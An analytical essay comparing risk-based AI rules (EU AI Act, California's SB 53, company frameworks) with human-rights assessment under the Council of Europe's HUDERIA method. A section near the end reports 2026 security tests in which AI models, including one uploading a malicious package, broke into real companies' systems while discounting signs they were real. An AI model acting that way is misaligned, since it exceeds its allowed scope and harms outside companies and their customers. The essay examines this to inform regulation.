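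These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. For now, the Act does not require a bank to assess how an AI credit score affects its customers' rights. The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, so the Act still requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks.

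### California's law and the companies' own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

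Companies' own frameworks set an even higher threshold for harm. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. The framework focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Rules | Status | Where fundamental rights appear |
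|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025, enforceable for new models since August 2026 | Definitions of systemic risk and serious incident |
| Code of practice | Voluntary | One of five types of risk, but barely mentioned in the four that signatories must always assess |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Article 27 assessment by some users of the systems |
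| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not in the developers' duties |
| Company frameworks | Written by the companies, though SB 53 makes large developers publish one | Not a separate category of risk |

Scholars disagree about how well risk-based rules protect rights. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that the AI Act puts fundamental rights at the heart of a risk-based framework. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argue that the Act moved away from the approach of EU data protection law and so protects people less effectively. Data protection law gives everyone a right to see the data a company holds on them, even if the data is harmless, whereas a person's protection under the AI Act depends largely on the system's risk category.

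Pavlidis has a point, since the Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, whatever their benefits. But Leufer and Hidvegi's criticism fits the rules on frontier models better. Under those rules, the developer owes its safety duties to a regulator, and the people the model affects get no new rights against the developer.

The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse is harsher, concluding in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that none of the three major systems of AI regulation genuinely serves human rights. His conditions for success include the practical ability to enforce rules on the main developers and a strong domestic AI industry. The EU has more detailed rules than the United States, where most of the developers are based.

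### HUDERIA, step by step

The Council of Europe has tried to combine the two approaches in HUDERIA, its voluntary assessment method, which uses the vocabulary of risk management to assess harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers approved the method in February 2025 and a set of accompanying checklists in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page.

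The checklists in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) give many examples of AI systems, including a chatbot that a city housing office uses to answer tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices. A team assessing the chatbot would go through four stages.

The team would start with context, writing down what the chatbot is for, what data it uses and whom it could affect. It would then look for factors that make harm more likely, such as poor training data or a history of discrimination in housing. It would also ask whether the city needs the chatbot at all, since a few more people answering the phone might work better. If harm to rights seems insignificant or unlikely, the team can stop here. It can also decide that the system should not be built.

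Next the team consults the people affected, especially those at greatest risk or with the least say in how the system works. In this case, these people might include tenants who speak little of the local language. Under HUDERIA, team members also consider how their own background limits what they notice. A team of well-paid homeowners, for example, may not know how frightening or confusing an eviction notice can be.

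The third stage is a detailed assessment of each possible harm, using four variables:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm would be. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline for an appeal could lose their home.

- **Scope** covers how many people the harm would affect and for how long. Here the team should also consider whether the chatbot could add to the effects of other systems, such as software that decides on housing benefit.

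- **Reversibility** is how far anyone could restore the tenant's earlier situation. The office can correct a wrong bill, but it cannot easily return a flat that another family has moved into.

- **Probability** is how likely the harm is, based on evidence and expert judgement.

The last stage is a plan to deal with the harms in a fixed order of preference. The office should first try to avoid a harm, for example by passing every question about deadlines to a member of staff. If that is impossible, it should reduce the harm, then restore the tenant's position, and pay compensation only if nothing else works. The plan should also tell tenants how to complain. The team repeats the assessment when circumstances change, for instance when the supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot.

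HUDERIA leaves nearly all the difficult decisions to the team. It has no formula for combining the four variables and no threshold above which a project must stop. Users may change the order of the stages or leave some out. The Council of Europe planned to add materials during 2026, including detailed questions for consultations.

The checklists cover some problems of frontier AI. They include questions about malicious use, about systems whose abilities grow or whose owners find new purposes for them, and about built-in limits that keep a system within its intended scope. But their examples are mostly specialised products with a known purpose and known users. A team assessing a new general-purpose model would have to imagine thousands of uses, and it could hardly consult everyone those uses might affect.

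### Who has tried HUDERIA

Ukraine ran the main trial in 2024 and 2025. Leslie and Klymchuk's *From Treaty to Practice* reports that the country's digital ministry gave each participating company a mentor with legal expertise. The products, none of which was a frontier model, included a video analysis platform, a fitness app, a tool that fills in doctors' reports, and software for people who have autism or are recovering from trauma.

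Participants asked for basic training in human rights and for more examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. They also wanted a tool to check compliance with the AI Act at the same time. These requests suggest that the companies took the exercise seriously but found it hard to do without help. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services that its AI sandbox offers companies.

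Leslie and Klymchuk call the trial a blueprint for putting the Framework Convention into practice. They are not neutral observers, because Leslie's university helped to develop HUDERIA and Klymchuk advises a deputy minister. They write that mentoring turned abstract criteria into design decisions, but do not describe any of those decisions. The trial showed that small companies can complete the process, but did not show whether it prevents harm, which would require comparing their products with similar ones that nobody had assessed.

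The Council of Europe has also trained people to use HUDERIA. About 90 people attended a course in Strasbourg in June 2025, according to the Council's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*, and experts discussed the new checklists there in February 2026. When HUDERIA was only a proposal, ECNL and Data & Society, two research and advocacy organisations, warned that it would take significant work to develop and test. That is still true for frontier AI, since no major developer is known to have published a HUDERIA assessment of a model.

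The Americas have no equivalent for companies. *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations* (Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, 2024) turns the region's case law into a practical framework, but only for governments' own use of AI.

### Five differences

Risk-based rules for frontier AI focus mainly on large-scale harm, whereas under human rights law one preventable death can be a violation. Under SB 53, for example, a model that could contribute to 40 deaths in one incident would not pose a catastrophic risk unless it could also do enormous damage to property. The difference matters for serious but scattered harms, such as suicides encouraged by chatbots, because each death is a separate incident and none may reach a threshold. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that harms to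 individuals can add up to a catastrophe.

In a risk framework, benefits to many can often outweigh harm to a few, since the developer decides which risks are acceptable. Human rights law allows fewer trade-offs. No benefit can justify torture, for example. The Council of Europe explains in its handbook on human rights and AI that governments may limit other rights, such as privacy, but only for a legitimate purpose and by the least restrictive means. The handbook also cites *Dubetska v. Ukraine* (2011), a case about families living beside a coal mine and a coal-processing plant. The European Court held that a state must use "detailed and rigorous data" to justify making a few people bear a heavy burden for everyone else.

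HUDERIA is less strict than this. Under it, a team assesses whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and, as a further question, whether the system is incompatible with human rights. A team that answered only the first question could approve a system that helps a million people and severely harms a hundred.

A victim can take a human rights complaint to an international court without a regulator's permission, though only against a state and usually after years in national courts. Under the EU AI Act, anyone can report a suspected breach to a national authority, but only companies that build products on general-purpose models have a specific right to complain to the AI Office, which supervises those models. In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

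Under the European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty on rights such as health and fair working conditions, trade unions and some non-governmental organisations can also bring collective complaints without naming a victim. According to the handbook, only 16 states have ratified the protocol that allows this. They include France but not the United Kingdom. A union could therefore complain that France fails to protect workers who label violent material for AI companies, but the decision would not be legally binding.

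The AI Office can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model from the market, which a human rights court cannot do. But the fine does not go to the people the model harmed. Article 13 of the European Convention gives victims a right to an effective remedy in their own country, which may include an investigation and compensation. Ordinary liability law may be more useful to someone who wants money from the developer. EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software, including AI.

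Risk-based rules have an advantage over human rights law in that they make the developer justify its decision, normally before release. The code of practice requires it to explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. In a human rights case, the state has to justify itself, usually after the harm. But a developer that has satisfied the AI Office owes no explanation to the people who will bear the remaining risk. A rights-based procedure would require an explanation that they could understand and challenge.

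### When AI models broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers entered real companies' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its September post, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and had discounted signs that the systems were real, but had not tried to hide what they did.

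CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company during a test. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

Developers run such tests partly because risk frameworks call for them. A company cannot tell whether its model is dangerously good at hacking without testing that ability. The frameworks also require companies to report some accidents. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories of the code must tell the AI Office within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Meta has not signed the code, so it is bound only by the Act's general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

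Even these duties may not have applied. The AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. That exception was written with planned trials in mind, and it does not neatly fit a test that was meant to be a simulation. The incidents were probably not reportable under SB 53 because nobody is known to have died or been injured, the damage does not appear to have approached a billion dollars, and Anthropic found no deception in the four incidents it examined.

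The larger gap is that neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to warn the companies whose systems its models entered, help them repair the damage or pay for it. A developer may do all of this voluntarily, and other laws on data breaches or negligence may apply, but the rules written for frontier AI are mainly about informing the authorities.

A HUDERIA assessment before the tests would have started by listing everyone the tests could affect if the simulation failed, including the owners of outside systems, customers whose data those systems held and programmers who used the software repository. The testers would then have considered how serious the harm to each group could be and whether anyone could undo it. They could delete a malicious package, for example, but could not undo the disclosure of a stolen medical record.

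The plan would follow from those answers. To avoid harm, the testers could run the model on machines with no physical connection to the internet. To reduce harm, they could have a person watch outgoing traffic and stop the test at the first unexpected connection. If a model escaped the test environment anyway, they would contact the affected companies, remove whatever it had left behind and pay for the clean-up. People whose data the model had read would know whom to ask about it. After an accident, the testers would review the plan before testing again.

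HUDERIA would probably not have found the configuration error. Only a technical check could have found it, and a good risk framework would require one. A rights assessment would have helped more with the consequences, because the developer would have decided in advance what it owed to outsiders.

Human rights law also places duties on governments after such an accident. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone posted a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not let the police make the internet provider identify the person. The European Court ruled that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. By analogy, a government should have laws that let investigators find out which model entered a system and what it read. Most hacking laws require intent, so an accidental break-in by a model might not be a crime. The people affected would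 then have to bring civil claims, and would need the developer's records to prove them.

Companies would have different rights in different regions. In Europe, a company can claim to be the victim of a human rights violation, as Google did in a case against Russia. The Inter-American Court decided in a 2016 advisory opinion that companies generally cannot, so in Latin America a company's customers or employees would have to bring the case.

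### Do rights assessments become paperwork?

The most practical objection is that a developer would treat a rights assessment as paperwork. It could hire consultants to write a polished document, hold a few meetings with charities and release the model on schedule. HUDERIA makes this easy because it is voluntary and lets the developer choose its own method. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* supports such assessments but warns against turning them into one-off compliance documents. It recommends updating them whenever the model, its supplier or its use changes substantially. It also recommends giving regulators, workers' representatives and affected communities enough information to check that the safeguards work.

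Risk frameworks have the same weakness, because a developer can report pages of test scores without having a working system behind them. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticizes the code of practice for requiring measurable levels of risk without adequately explaining how to turn its requirements into such a system.

Even a dull assessment can be useful later because it records what a company knew. If a regulator received a copy, the assessment can also help to prove what the government knew, as the expert report did in the Istanbul rubbish tip case. However, lawyers may then advise companies to write as vaguely as possible. This is a convincing objection to a voluntary procedure, but a much weaker one where an independent authority can reject a poor assessment and delay the release.

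### Unlikely catastrophes and harm to everyone

A harder objection to answer is that rights-based procedures work badly for disasters that are improbable but enormous. HUDERIA allows a team to end its assessment early if the possible harm is "insignificant or unlikely". Taken literally, this would let a developer ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model helps to start a pandemic. If the pandemic would kill ten million people, that chance amounts to ten thousand expected deaths, more than many certain harms would cause. A sensible team would continue the assessment, because HUDERIA also tells it to consider severity, but nothing in the method compels it to do so. Human rights courts have a similar difficulty, since they usually look for a real and immediate risk.

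Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life requires precaution. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This finding is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a developer cannot use it to decide which tests to run or when to stop training.

Druzin and colleagues also criticised the AI Act in March 2025 for not directly confronting the risk of human extinction. Four months later, the code of practice listed loss of control among the risks that signatories must always assess. This risk-based code has given developers more specific instructions on the subject than any human rights body has.

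The rules on who counts as a victim make it hard to bring a human rights claim about a harm that threatens everyone at once. An engineered virus would threaten almost everyone, so nobody could easily show beforehand that they were in special danger. HUDERIA's questions about vulnerable groups would still be useful, because a pandemic kills more people where hospitals are poor, but they would not help much in deciding whether the model was too dangerous to exist.

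Defenders of the rights-based approach can point to Article 16 of the Framework Convention, which requires governments to consider banning certain uses of AI. This duty applies even without a victim, and it lets a government act on behalf of the whole population. HUDERIA goes further in one respect, because its first stage includes considering whether anyone should develop the system at all. But it usually leaves that decision to the organisation that wants to build the system, and a company that has already spent billions of dollars on a model is unlikely to decide against it.

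For these dangers, capability tests and limits on release are more useful than a rights assessment. Adding the rights-based questions would still take little extra work, because signatories of the code of practice already write a safety report on each frontier model for the AI Office. The European Commission could ask them to state in that report who would bear the remaining risks, how those people could complain, and what the company would do for them if its safeguards failed.
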